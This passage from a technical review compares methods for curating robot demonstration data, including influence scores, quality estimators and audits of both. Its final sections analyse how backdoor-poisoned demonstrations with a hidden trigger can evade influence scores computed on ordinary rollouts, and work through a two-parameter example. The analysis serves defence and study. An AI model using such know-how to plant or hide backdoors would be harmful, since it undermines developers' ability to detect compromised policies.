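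Removing data raised success on only one of the three tasks, Transport. On Lift, the policy trained on all the demonstrations, including clumsy ones, already succeeded every time, and about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On Transport, CUPID-Quality, which adds a quality term, produced a better policy than the benchmark's official diffusion policy while using fewer than 100 of the 300 demonstrations and a network less than a tenth of the size. Agia and colleagues suggest that clumsy data does most harm in tasks that demand precision. These results fit that explanation, although three tasks are not many to generalise from.

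A knot-tying task on a real Franka arm supports the same conclusion. The robot had to wind a rope around a cleat in a figure eight, which requires precise handling of a soft object. The 160 demonstrations fell evenly into four quality levels. The best kept a steady pace without errors, while the worst varied in pace and included repeated attempts. CUPID raised the success rate by an average of 38% across the removal and selection tests, and CUPID-Quality raised it further.

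### Good demonstrations that do harm

The RoboMimic labels can also be used to check whether the demonstrations that people rate highly are the ones that help the policy. Agia and colleagues included an "oracle" that removes the lowest-rated demonstrations first. As it removed them, the average rating of the remaining data rose steadily, but success fell on two of the three tasks. DemInf, which favours diverse and predictable demonstrations, kept higher-rated data than any other method except the oracle, yet policies trained on CUPID's lower-rated selections did as well or better. CUPID-Quality beat the oracle in three of five comparisons.

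Agia and colleagues attribute this to the redundancy, balance and coverage of the data, which ratings of individual demonstrations don't measure. A hesitant run in which the gripper misses the nut and tries again may get a low rating, but the policy can learn from it what to do after a miss.

Agia and colleagues built two further tasks for the Franka arm in which every demonstration succeeds but the mixture of demonstrations causes problems. In **TuckBox**, the robot has to move a box under a shelf. Of the 120 demonstrations, 80 slide the box straight in, which looks like the better technique because it is smoother and takes a single step. The other 40 first pick the box up and set it down in front of the shelf. For the test, the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the box, which the camera could not see, and sliding no longer worked reliably. The policy trained on the original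 mixture always slid the box and failed in every rollout.

CUPID traced these failures to the sliding demonstrations and ranked those demonstrations low. Policies trained on its selections picked the box up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts, about as often as policies trained on the selections of an oracle that chose all the pick-and-place demonstrations first. Demo-SCORE, which learns to distinguish successful rollouts from failed ones, could not run because there were no successful rollouts to learn from. The quality term in CUPID-Quality had helped with the knot but hurt performance here. Like DemInf, CUPID-Quality scored the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as lower quality, so both methods removed demonstrations of both kinds and their policies kept sliding the box.

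The cut-off may have made CUPID look slightly better than it is. In the TuckBox removal test, Agia and colleagues removed 66% of the data, which is about the share of demonstrations that showed sliding (two thirds). A developer who did not know the mixture would have had no reason to choose that number.

In **Bookshelf**, the robot has to take a particular book from a shelf. If the book stands alone, a horizontal pull works. If another book lies on top, the robot has to pull vertically or the upper book falls. The 120 demonstrations contain equal numbers of the two motions, but the backgrounds are uneven:

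| Situation | Background | Correct motion | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Book underneath another | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Book underneath another | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

With a white background, three out of four demonstrations pull horizontally. The policy partly learned to rely on the background, so in tests with a white background it often pulled horizontally even when a second book lay on top. It succeeded in 44% of rollouts. CUPID identified the horizontal pulls against white as the source of the failures. After CUPID removed half the data, the retrained policy succeeded in 84% of rollouts. Each figure comes from only 25 rollouts, but a difference of ten successes is too large to be explained by luck in the test runs.

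Demo-SCORE went wrong on Bookshelf. The failed rollouts all had a second book in view, so its classifier appears to have associated the second book with failure. Removing demonstrations with stacked books would make the real problem worse, because those demonstrations teach the vertical pull. CUPID avoids this mistake because it compares demonstrations and rollouts by how they affect the policy's parameters, and by that measure a failed horizontal pull is closest to other horizontal pulls against a white background.

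Both experiments worked because the failures occurred in the rollouts that CUPID used for scoring. CUPID needed no separate information about the weight or the background that caused them. If it had scored the TuckBox data using rollouts with the original box, sliding would have succeeded, each success would have counted as +1, and the sliding demonstrations would have risen to the top of the ranking. Agia and colleagues do not report such a test, but this result follows from the way CUPID calculates its score. The same problem would have arisen in Bookshelf if every scoring rollout had shown a book standing alone.

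Xu and colleagues found similar conflicts when they used ATHENA on single tasks with a real two-armed robot. In Box Return, a task much like TuckBox, demonstrators usually dragged the box when there was clutter on the table, because nothing stood in the way. The policy learned to associate clutter with dragging and ran into an obstacle when one was in its path. Curation raised success from 52% to 74%. In Stack Bowls, about a third of the demonstrations began with the left arm and the rest with the right. Either order works, so each recording looks fine on its own, but a policy trained on both sometimes sent the two arms towards different bowls at once and stalled. Curation raised success from 56% to 68%.

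### Larger collections and other models

A company that trains one VLA on many tasks has a different problem from a laboratory with 120 demonstrations of a single task. Xu and colleagues tested ATHENA on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for robots with two arms, using 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks. They removed different shares of the data, fine-tuned π0 on the rest, and measured success both in ordinary scenes and in harder, randomised ones. They also used the data chosen for π0 to train a newer model, π0.5. The average success rates were:

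| Share removed | π0, ordinary | π0, randomised | π0.5, ordinary | π0.5, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.4% | 57.0% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 44.7% | 17.7% | 67.3% | 37.8% |
| 25% | 42.0% | 14.8% | 64.2% | 37.2% |
| 50% | 43.4% | 17.3% | 63.3% | 34.2% |
| 75% | 35.4% | 12.4% | 53.9% | 26.7% |
| 90% | 23.9% | 9.7% | 37.9% | 16.8% |

For π0, the main finding is that half the data could be removed without lowering success. The improvements are only one or two points, which is probably about as much as results vary between training runs. Success drops below the full-data level when 25% of the data is removed, then recovers at 50%.

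The improvement for π0.5 looks much bigger, but the full-data policy had strange results. It rang a bell in 6% of ordinary scenes and in 85% of the scenes meant to be harder. Four of the 50 tasks (the bell, an alarm clock, a hammer and a laptop) account for more than half of the ten-point gain in ordinary scenes. Something besides low-quality demonstrations may have lowered the full-data policy's performance on those four.

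The amount of data also mattered. When Xu and colleagues used only 5 or 10 tasks and removed half the demonstrations, every method did worse than training on all the data. With 25 tasks, using ATHENA to remove 10% of the demonstrations raised average success from 25.9% to 32.5%. In a three-task experiment, curating 150 demonstrations made little difference, but removing half of a more varied pool of 1,650 raised success in ordinary scenes from 36.3% to 48.3%. This agrees with the results for Square, where the dataset had no surplus demonstrations.

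On the real robot, Xu and colleagues used 120 demonstrations of each of six tasks, from putting fruit in a basket to fetching items from two shelves. They ran each policy 25 times per task. The policy trained on all the data succeeded in 60.0% of trials, and the policy trained on the two thirds that ATHENA rated best succeeded in 68.0%. Removing a random third lowered success to 50.0%. With 150 trials per policy, the eight-point gain over full data has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could be chance. The 18-point advantage over random removal is much more convincing, and shows that ATHENA picked better data to discard than chance would.

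Dass and colleagues tested DataMIL, which selects data from other tasks, on 50 simulated MetaWorld tasks. Each task had five expert demonstrations and a pool that mixed expert runs of all the tasks with poor runs by a partly trained agent. DataMIL chose the top 10% of the pool, and the resulting policies did about 10% better on average than those from the best competing method. On one task, moving an object around a wall, the policy trained on selected data succeeded seven times as often as the one trained on the whole pool, while the one trained on only the five expert demonstrations almost always failed. Most of the pool was irrelevant or poor by design, so this is an easier setting for curation than a dataset recorded for one task.

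DataMIL also had the highest average success on ten longer simulated tasks, for which it chose from 4,500 human demonstrations, and in four tests on real robots. The real-robot tests drew on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of datasets from many laboratories. One test used a type of robot that was not in the collection, but DataMIL found data from other robots that improved the robot's success rate.

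The demonstrations that DataMIL ranked highest and lowest in this collection often looked alike and came from the same robot or dataset. Dass and colleagues explain that similar scenes can contain quite different actions, some that help with the new task and some that hinder it. A person therefore can't always spot a harmful demonstration by eye.

*Quality over Quantity* (QoQ) reports a small test of the same kind. From 80 demonstrations of picking up a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum, QoQ selected the half it scored as most useful for picking up a banana. The policy trained on that half succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for the policy trained on Behavior Retrieval's selection. QoQ's rankings were also fairly stable across three random seeds, with an agreement score of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 for Flow Retrieval and 0.33 for Behavior Retrieval.

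QoQ's developers also tested it on DROID, a dataset recorded in many different places. They took 200 demonstrations of moving pens and pencils, 67 of which had failed, and used 20 successful ones as the trusted set. QoQ kept a higher share of successful runs than either retrieval method, which shows that it can separate successes from failures when the camera angle and the room keep changing. The developers did not retrain a policy on the selected demonstrations, so it is unknown whether the robot would have improved.

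Data that helps one policy often helps another. Agia and colleagues used CUPID with small diffusion policies to select data, then fine-tuned π0 on that data for the knot and TuckBox tasks. Success rose considerably on both, so a laboratory could score its data with a small policy and train a large one on the demonstrations it selects. The experiment also showed that bad demonstrations still hurt π0 despite its pretraining on a great deal of robot data. The transfer was not perfect. π0 did better than the diffusion policies on uncurated data, but with curated data it did no better than they did, and sometimes slightly worse.

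### Comparison with simpler rules

Most of these experiments compare influence scores with using the full data or with other elaborate methods. *Auditing Offline Demonstration Pruning for Online Robot Deployment*, a 2026 ICML paper, examines whether a method that needs much less computation would have done as well. It proposes four checks and applies them to TRAK-Traj, a version of TRAK that scores whole demonstrations, using data from several operators on RoboMimic's can task.

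The first check is a paired comparison with random removal. For each random seed, one policy trains on the data left after removal by score, and another on the data left after removing the same amount at random. TRAK-Traj did better than random removal with nine of ten seeds, and by 4.7 percentage points on average, over 300 rollouts per method. The statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about nine points, so the advantage is probably real but may be small.

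The second check compares the score with alternatives that take less compute, and TRAK-Traj did less well here. A TracIn-style score tied with it. Removing demonstrations by length did better than both, and this requires only a count of the recorded steps, with no policy or gradient.

The third check repeats the comparison on data held back from the first round, in case the result was specific to one dataset. On a separate set of mixed-quality demonstrations, the length rule again beat both TRAK-Traj and random removal. The fourth check looks at which demonstrations each rule removed, to find out why it worked. Of the 270 demonstrations that the length rule removed from the mixed-quality data, 260 came from the worse quality levels. Less skilled operators evidently took longer, so the length of a run was an excellent indicator of skill.

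These checks weaken some of the earlier results more than others. The CUPID and ATHENA experiments include random removal as a baseline. Dass and colleagues used it for Open X-Embodiment, where training on everything was impractical. The QoQ experiments lack this baseline, which matters little for the can task with 100 failures. Random removal would have left about as many failures as successes, so it could hardly explain a success rate of 99.2%. The baseline matters more when the gain over full data is small. In the RoboTwin experiments, Xu and colleagues found that random removal also brought some improvement, so part of a gain over full data may not depend on which demonstrations were removed. *CuraEval* (2026), an evaluation of curation methods on data from operators of different skill, notes that a study of one smoothness score also lacks a random baseline for its trained policies.

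The missing length baseline is a more serious gap for CUPID's results on RoboMimic. Agia and colleagues tried ranking demonstrations by loss, by the policy's uncertainty and by the diversity of states and actions, and dropped these baselines because they did poorly, but they do not report testing length. Curation helped most on Transport, another RoboMimic task with operators of mixed skill, so a length rule might have achieved some of the same gain. How much is unknown, because the audit did not test CUPID itself.

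A demonstration's length can also affect its influence score unnoticed. CUPID's formula for demonstrations of unequal length sums over all the steps, so long demonstrations tend to score further from zero than short ones. ATHENA divides by the number of steps to avoid this. *CuraEval* reports that length and quality have also been confounded in studies that used deliberately damaged demonstrations.

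The cut-off is also a reason to take the third check seriously. Agia and colleagues kept CUPID's other settings the same across all six tasks, which guards against tuning the method to each one. But if a developer tries five cut-offs and reports the best, some of its advantage will be luck, and the developer needs a fresh test to measure how much.

Length is also a limited guide to a demonstration's quality. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that keeps the shortest demonstrations, and their real robot then succeeded 47.3% of the time, slightly below random removal and far below ATHENA's 68.0%. They describe all 720 of those demonstrations as high quality, so a long run did not necessarily mean a poor operator. The rule would probably have done even worse on TuckBox. Picking the box up and putting it down takes an extra step, so the rule would have kept the sliding demonstrations, and the robot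 would have continued to fail.

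## Quality estimators that do not measure influence

A quality estimator scores a demonstration without estimating how it changes the trained policy. One of the simplest, removing the longest demonstrations, beat TRAK-Traj on RoboMimic's can task. Some estimators measure how the arm moves, while others compare a demonstration with the rest of the dataset or with rollouts. Most need far less computation than influence scores, and many can run before policy training. Each relies on an assumption about what good demonstrations look like, and a harmful demonstration may also satisfy that assumption.

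### DemInf: varied but predictable actions

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced DemInf, which favours demonstrations whose actions are varied overall but predictable in each situation. They combine the two properties in the mutual information between states and actions, which measures how much the robot's state reveals about the operator's next action:

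$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. $H(A)$ is high when the robot does many different things during a task. $H(A\mid S)$ is low when operators do the same thing in the same situation, which makes them easier to copy. Without the $H(A)$ term, a dataset in which the arm never moved would get the best possible score.

To estimate this from a few hundred demonstrations, DemInf first uses two neural networks to compress the observations and the actions into short lists of numbers. For each recorded step, it then finds the distance to the $k$-th most similar step, counting two steps as close only if both their observations and their actions are close. Finally, it counts how many other observations lie within that distance ($n_s$) and how many other actions do ($n_a$). Apart from constants, the score of the step is

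$$-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

Suppose the gripper is just above the cup and $k$ is 5. If every operator closes the gripper there, the five most similar steps are very close, and perhaps only those five observations lie within that distance. If some operators close the gripper while others hesitate or move sideways, the program must search farther to find five steps that are similar in both observation and action, and 40 observations may lie within that larger distance. The higher count lowers the score by about 2.

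DemInf averages the step scores over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages. Hejna and colleagues advise against removing single steps, because some necessary actions are hard to predict. In skilled demonstrations of the square-nut task, the score was lowest around the grasp, because the exact moment the gripper closes varies.

On RoboMimic's camera data, DemInf's rankings agreed with human quality ratings better than any competing method's. Policies trained on its selections did over 10% better on the can task than policies trained on all the data. On the square-nut task, only DemInf's selections produced better policies than the full data. Hejna and colleagues also recorded two tasks on a real Franka arm, with deliberate mistakes in half the demonstrations. For loading a dish rack, DemInf separated the good demonstrations from the bad ones perfectly. For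 putting a pen in a cup, the policy trained on the half DemInf selected did much better than one trained on a random half, but slightly worse than one trained on everything. Each real-robot result comes from only 15 trials.

DemInf assumes that every demonstration completes the task. It can also give pauses high scores, because a robot that stands still is very predictable. Cowling's recordings contained such a pause. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses before using the score.

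### Demo-SCORE: resemblance to successful rollouts

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) presents Demo-SCORE, which uses the robot's own failures, as CUPID does, but does not calculate influence. Demo-SCORE trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs versions of it saved at several stages of training, called checkpoints. It then trains a small classifier to predict from the robot's joint state at a single moment whether the rollout succeeded.

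A classifier can easily memorise the quirks of one set of rollouts. Chen and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier on the rollouts from each checkpoint except the last, and keep the one that best predicts the outcomes at the last checkpoint. Without this step, average success on a simulated square-nut task was 88.5% instead of 94.4%.

Next, Demo-SCORE applies the classifier to every step of a demonstration and averages the predicted chances of success. It discards the demonstration if this average is lower than the average over the classifier's training rollouts. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose how many demonstrations to remove, unlike with CUPID. Across six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations, Demo-SCORE removed between 16% and 67%.

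All the demonstrations in these tests succeeded, but some used strategies that the robot could not reproduce reliably, such as gripping a marker by the edge of its cap. Averaged over the mixtures, Demo-SCORE raised success on the square-nut task from 79.9% to 94.4%, and on a two-armed peg insertion from 58.3% to 90.8%. The best competing method, which added successful rollouts to the training data, reached 88.2% and 79.9%. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, measured over 30 rollouts per policy. With fewer than 100 rollouts in total, Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0% on the square-nut task.

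Demo-SCORE needs an initial policy that attempts the different strategies and sometimes succeeds, which is why it could not run on TuckBox. Its classifier can also learn a false cue, as it apparently did on Bookshelf. When Agia and colleagues replaced influence with plain similarity to successful rollouts, the results were about as good as Demo-SCORE's but worse than CUPID's on every task.

### Scores for smooth and typical motion

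The case for smoothness comes from research on human movement, in which skilled reaches are smooth and unskilled ones contain many small corrections. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, adapt a measure from rehabilitation medicine called spectral arc length. It breaks the speed of the gripper over time into frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve:

$$\text{SAL}=-\sum_{k}\sqrt{\Delta f_k^{\,2}+\Delta L_k^{\,2}}$$

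Each term is the length of one short piece of the curve. $\Delta f_k$ is the gap between two neighbouring frequencies, and $\Delta L_k$ is the difference between the logarithms of their strengths. A recording of $T$ steps has $T/2$ such pieces. A single deliberate reach gives a short curve and a score close to zero. Tremor and hesitation add jagged high frequencies, which make the curve longer and the score more negative.

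Kulkarni and colleagues add a second score, trajectory-envelope distance (TED). They cut each demonstration wherever the gripper opens or closes, fit a smooth curve to each piece and measure how far the recorded motion strays from it. The cuts avoid penalising the abrupt change that a grasp requires. On a real block-pushing task, a policy trained on the half of the data with the best TED scores succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 68% for the full data and an average of 59% for random halves. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that somebody has already removed the failed demonstrations, and acknowledge that a smooth demonstration may still be poor.

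Bedi tests smoothness alongside four general-purpose scores:

- **Action variance** is the spread of the recorded actions. Bedi's first audit treats a large spread as good, and the second treats it as bad.
- **An isolation forest** looks for outliers. It splits the data at random again and again, and a demonstration that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual. Bedi gives it summaries of the actions, such as their mean and spread.
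- **Nearest neighbours** measures how far a demonstration lies from the ones most like it. Its summaries also include the states, so they reflect where the arm went as well as the commands it received.
- **Trajectory alignment** compares the states in a demonstration with the average behaviour in a dataset.

### Bedi's first audit: noise and early release

Bedi's first audit applies the scores to two versions of the simulated pick-and-place dataset, one with noisy runs and one with early releases. After scoring the demonstrations, Bedi trained every policy on 150 of those that remained, so that the amount of data could not affect the comparison. The table gives results for six of the seven scores:

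| Score | AUROC, noisy | Policy success, noisy | AUROC, early release | Policy success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | not reported | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | not reported | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Action variance | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |
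| No curation | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Clean data only | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |

The isolation forest was excellent at detecting noise but close to chance on early releases. Opening the gripper too soon changes the states but barely changes a summary of the actions, and only the two scores that use the states detected this fault. Bedi chose the two kinds of fault partly to show this contrast, so the failure of the action-only scores is less surprising than it looks from the numbers.

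An AUROC of 0.00 means action variance ranked every noisy demonstration above every clean one. With the opposite sign, it would have been a perfect detector. Bedi reversed the sign in the second audit, where the fault was an early release, but the AUROC was still below 0.5, at 0.28. A developer would have to know the fault in advance to choose the right sign.

The nearest-neighbour score detected early releases well, but using it added only 12.0 percentage points to the success rate, compared with the 26.7 that clean data would have added. That is 45% of the loss, although Bedi calls it a third. Trajectory alignment, with an AUROC of 0.76, added barely a point. Bedi suggests that the faulty demonstrations distort the dataset average that alignment uses for comparison, and that a score may also discard useful clean demonstrations.

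Smoothness was no better than chance at identifying noisy demonstrations, yet a policy trained on the demonstrations it kept did almost as well as one trained on clean data. Filtering by smoothness may have removed the most damaging noisy demonstrations, or the result may be luck. For noisy data, success rates had a standard deviation of up to 20 percentage points across training runs. The AUROC values varied much less and are more reliable.

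### Episode length as a hidden shortcut

Bedi's second audit used LIBERO, a more realistic simulator. After dropping the object, the arm carried on until the time limit of 500 steps, whereas successful runs ended after about 325. Because of this difference, five of the scores, including length itself, separated good recordings from bad perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps to remove the difference in length, the AUROC fell to 0.44 for the isolation forest and 0.71 for nearest neighbours. Most of the drops happened before the cut, so most of the shortened recordings of failures still contained the fault.

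The same shortcut appears with real operators. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, tested spectral arc length on RoboMimic's can task, where the less skilled operators took about twice as long as the skilled ones. Spectral arc length separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.952, but demonstration length alone scored 0.957. Longer recordings get worse scores even if the motion is equally smooth, because the formula adds up $T/2$ terms and each one contributes a little noise. Among demonstrations of similar length, the AUROC of spectral arc length fell to 0.628. That comparison included only seven demonstrations by less skilled operators, but Bassi found the same pattern on the square-nut task.

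Another smoothness score fares even worse under analysis. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes ranking demonstrations by spectral power, the summed strength of all the frequencies in the gripper's position. *CuraEval* shows that this sum reduces to

$$W=T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t\rVert^2=T^2\;\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

where $x_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$ and the bar denotes an average. Shuffling the positions into a random order would make the motion wildly jerky without changing $W$ at all. The average squared position varies little between demonstrations of the same task, so the score is nearly a function of length. On the square-nut task, its ranking had a correlation of 0.999 with the ranking by length.

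Length can affect other methods too. Hejna and colleagues note that their deliberately bad Franka demonstrations were much longer than the good ones, which helped a competing method. Chen and colleagues tried a classifier designed to take in whole rollouts, but gave it only the first 100 steps of each because the length would have revealed the outcome.

In the best test, Bassi used 3,900 machine-generated demonstrations of the can task, all 150 steps long so that differences in length could not affect the result. Of these, 18% succeeded. Spectral arc length was close to guessing at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.454, and TED was worse than guessing at 0.376. Successful runs contained large, decisive movements that a simple curve fits badly. In a typical failure, the arm hovered almost motionless while the gripper opened and closed, and TED scored this as cleaner. Policies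 trained on the half that TED scored as cleaner succeeded in 24.0% of rollouts, compared with 36.0% for a random half. Bassi trained ten policies per condition, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, Bassi had to rebuild TED from its published description, and human failures may look different from machine-generated ones.

### When better detection does not give a better policy

The mismatch between detection and policy success in Bedi's second audit extends beyond the two scores mentioned at the start. After scoring the 80 shortened demonstrations, Bedi kept the 60 that each method rated best and trained three policies on them. "Gripper timing" measures when the gripper first reopens, and the ensemble combines it with smoothness:

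| Score | AUROC | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 0.440 | 3.3% |
| Action variance | 0.280 | 77.8% |
| No curation | – | 3.3% |
| 16 clean demonstrations only | – | 93.3% |

Bedi's explanation is that gripper timing kept faulty demonstrations with slightly later drops and discarded some clean ones, whereas trajectory alignment removed the most harmful ones. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the size of the difference. Every set of 60 contained at least 44 faulty demonstrations, so even perfect curation could lower the faulty share only from 80% to 73%, and alignment's ranking was far from perfect. Yet the policy trained on the demonstrations it selected did almost as well as one trained only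 on clean data. Action variance tended to rank faulty demonstrations above clean ones, yet the policy trained on its selection still reached 77.8%.

One possible explanation is that the policy is near a tipping point. It gives one gripper command in each situation, and conflicting demonstrations pull that command towards open or closed. If the two sides are nearly balanced, removing a few demonstrations could change the command and with it the outcome of almost every rollout. Small differences between selections, or between training runs, would then produce large differences in success. Bedi does not test this, but it fits the nearest-neighbour results, where success had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across three training runs.

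Bedi's third audit, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), tested whether it helps to score the approach, descent, lift and transport separately, each with its own method. It used the same mixture of 16 clean and 64 faulty demonstrations on three tasks, again kept 60, and trained five policies per condition. Scoring by phase was never the best option. A drop happens during the lift, so averaging in the scores for the other three phases dilutes the evidence.

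The individual training runs are more informative about the earlier puzzle. On the second task, five policies trained after curation with the same score succeeded in 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% of rollouts. Policies trained without curation averaged 64.0%, although Bedi writes that they fell to single digits on every task. On the first task, curated policies reached about 90% fairly consistently, so the surprising result recurs. On the third, no curation method got above 48.0%. Bedi attributes this to the faulty demonstrations that remained, but at least 44 remained on the first task too. The third audit therefore supports the view that these policies are unstable, but it doesn't explain why so many faulty demonstrations sometimes do so little harm.

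The second audit is also limited because Bedi set up nearest neighbours, trajectory alignment and the isolation forest with a separate collection of clean demonstrations. A policy trained on 47 clean demonstrations already succeeded in 90% of rollouts, so a developer with such a collection could train on it instead.

Bedi is the sole author of all three audits, which use small simulations and simple policies. Bedi reports a rank correlation of −0.14 between AUROC and policy success in the second audit, but the published figures give about +0.07. Seven scores are too few for either value to show much about whether detection and policy success are correlated.

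Bassi's fixed-length experiment gives better evidence of a gap between detecting failed demonstrations and improving the policy. Mean jerk, which measures abrupt changes in acceleration, was the best detector of failed demonstrations, with an AUROC of 0.706. Yet an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy trained without the jerkiest half of the demonstrations succeeded 33.2% of the time, no better than one trained without a random half. With a diffusion policy, the same selection raised success from 11.6% to 21.2%. The value of a curation score can therefore depend on the policy being trained.

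Even a useful ranking may not justify discarding data. In *CuraEval*, a diffusion policy trained on the shortest half of the square-nut demonstrations succeeded in 76.5% of rollouts, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for the full set. In the study's main comparisons, training on selected demonstrations, including those chosen by CUPID, was never significantly better than training on all of them. An apparent ten-point gain from removing the longest quarter disappeared under a different evaluation procedure.

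### Smooth, consistent and wrong

None of these studies tests its scores on deliberately poisoned demonstrations. Bedi's early releases come closest, because every faulty demonstration contains the same kind of wrong action in an otherwise competent run. Smoothness had an AUROC of 0.24 on them in the first audit, so it usually rated demonstrations that dropped the object above clean ones. A person who wanted to do harm would have no reason to shake or hesitate, so a score that measures clumsiness could miss their demonstrations.

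Consistent demonstrations can also be bad. If an operator always releases the cup at the same wrong place, the action is predictable, and DemInf can't detect the error because it has no information about where the cup should go. Comparing demonstrations with typical behaviour can help when bad ones are rare and visibly different, but it is less reliable when they are common enough to shape the average.

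A wrong instruction can also turn a good motion into a harmful demonstration. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, describe recordings in which the robot closes an oven but the instruction is to open it. They point out that such demonstrations look plausible and pass standard quality filters. Their method checks whether a demonstration's camera images and joint data resemble those of other demonstrations with the same instruction. When they mislabelled 30% of the demonstrations in one simulated collection, it detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.99. The method assumes that most labels are correct and that each task has several demonstrations, and it looks for mismatched instructions rather than poor motion.

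Some scores cannot detect a clean-label poison that changes the camera images but not the robot's motion. Demo-SCORE's classifier uses only joint states, and the smoothness scores use only the gripper's movement, so the demonstration's score would stay the same. DemInf can use images, but a change in its score would reflect how predictable the actions had become, not whether the images were genuine.

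Removing a fixed share of the data is also a poor defence when very few poisoned demonstrations are enough to compromise a policy. Bühler and Schutera found that a single poisoned episode cut success to 6.7% when the instruction contained the trigger word. A developer with 320 clean episodes and one poisoned episode could delete the 32 with the worst quality scores and still train a compromised policy, because the poisoned episode need not look clumsy.

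## Why a hidden trigger can escape scores based on normal operation

Influence scores estimate a demonstration's effect on one chosen behaviour of the policy. They seem better suited than quality estimators to finding poisoned demonstrations, because a successful poison has a large effect on the policy. But if the chosen behaviour is ordinary operation, a backdoor may hardly change the score.

The argument has three premises:

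1. An influence score depends only on a demonstration's effect on the attribution query.
2. Ordinary rollouts and trusted demonstrations do not contain the trigger.
3. A backdoor leaves the policy's behaviour almost unchanged when the trigger is absent.

If all of these conditions hold, a poisoned demonstration gets about the same score as a clean one, so a developer who deletes the lowest-ranked demonstrations will remove it only by chance.

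Influence scores depend on the query because the last step of the influence formula multiplies the change in the policy's parameters by $\nabla f$, the sensitivity of the query to those parameters. *TUCO* (2026), a method for choosing simulated demonstrations to train on alongside real ones, also defines influence as the change in a chosen evaluation metric. The sensitivity is zero for parameters the query does not depend on, so a demonstration can change them greatly without affecting its score. Neither CUPID's rollouts nor DataMIL's held-out demonstrations normally include a trigger.

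The trigger is absent from normal operation because testers usually have no reason to use it. Nobody checking Bühler and Schutera's robot arm would have added their invented trigger word to an instruction. Whether a backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged varies between experiments.

### A worked example

A policy with two parameters is enough to show the effect. Suppose a robot has to reach for a cup on its left or its right:

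$$a=p\cdot s+q\cdot x$$

Here $s$ is the cup's position (1 for right, −1 for left) and $a$ is how far the arm moves to the right. The remaining input, $x$, is 1 when the trigger, a certain sticker, is in view and 0 otherwise. The correct action is always $a=s$.

The dataset has 50 demonstrations of two steps each. In the 49 clean ones, the sticker is absent and the steps $(s,a)$ are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the poisoned one, the sticker is in view and the steps are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), so the arm goes one unit too far to the right both times. Training minimises half the squared error, averaged over the 100 steps, plus a small ridge penalty that discourages large parameters:

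$$\mathcal{L}(p,q)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\tfrac12\,(p\,s_i+q\,x_i-a_i)^2+\frac{0.01}{2}\,(p^2+q^2)$$

The best parameters are $p=0.990$ and $q=0.667$. When the cup is on the right and there is no sticker, the arm moves 0.990, exactly as it would if the developer had trained only on the 49 clean demonstrations. With the sticker in view, it moves 1.657 and overshoots the cup.

The Hessian is diagonal, with 1.01 for $p$ and 0.03 for $q$. All 100 steps constrain $p$, but only the two poisoned steps constrain $q$, so the loss is nearly flat in that direction. Summed over its two steps, the loss gradient is (−0.0198, 0) for a clean demonstration and (−0.0198, −0.667) for the poisoned one. Dividing by the Hessian and reversing the sign shows how far $p$ and $q$ move per unit of extra weight: (0.0196, 0) for a clean demonstration and (0.0196, 22.2) for the poisoned one. When the cup is on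 the right, the action changes as follows:

| Extra weight on | Action without the sticker | Action with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| A clean demonstration | +0.0196 | +0.0196 |
| The poisoned demonstration | +0.0196 | +22.2 |

The action without the sticker does not depend on $q$, so the formula multiplies the poison's large effect by zero. A score based on this action is the same for the poisoned demonstration as for the 49 clean ones, while a score based on the action with the sticker is more than a thousand times higher for the poisoned one. Only the query differs between the two cases; the policy, the data and the Hessian are the same. The poisoned demonstration also has an unusually large effect on its own loss (its self-influence), so a search can use self-influence to look for it without knowing the trigger.

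The numbers are rates, so the linear estimate is that removing the poisoned demonstration lowers the triggered action by 22.2/100, or 0.222. The true drop is 0.667, because $q$ returns to zero. The estimate is only a third of the true drop because the poisoned demonstration supplies two thirds of the curvature for $q$. This error does not affect the ranking.

The tie is exact only because the example is so symmetrical. The two poisoned steps change the robot's action when the sticker is absent by +0.340 and −0.320, while a clean step changes it by 0.0098. The two large effects almost cancel when the score adds them up. Scoring each step separately could reveal them.

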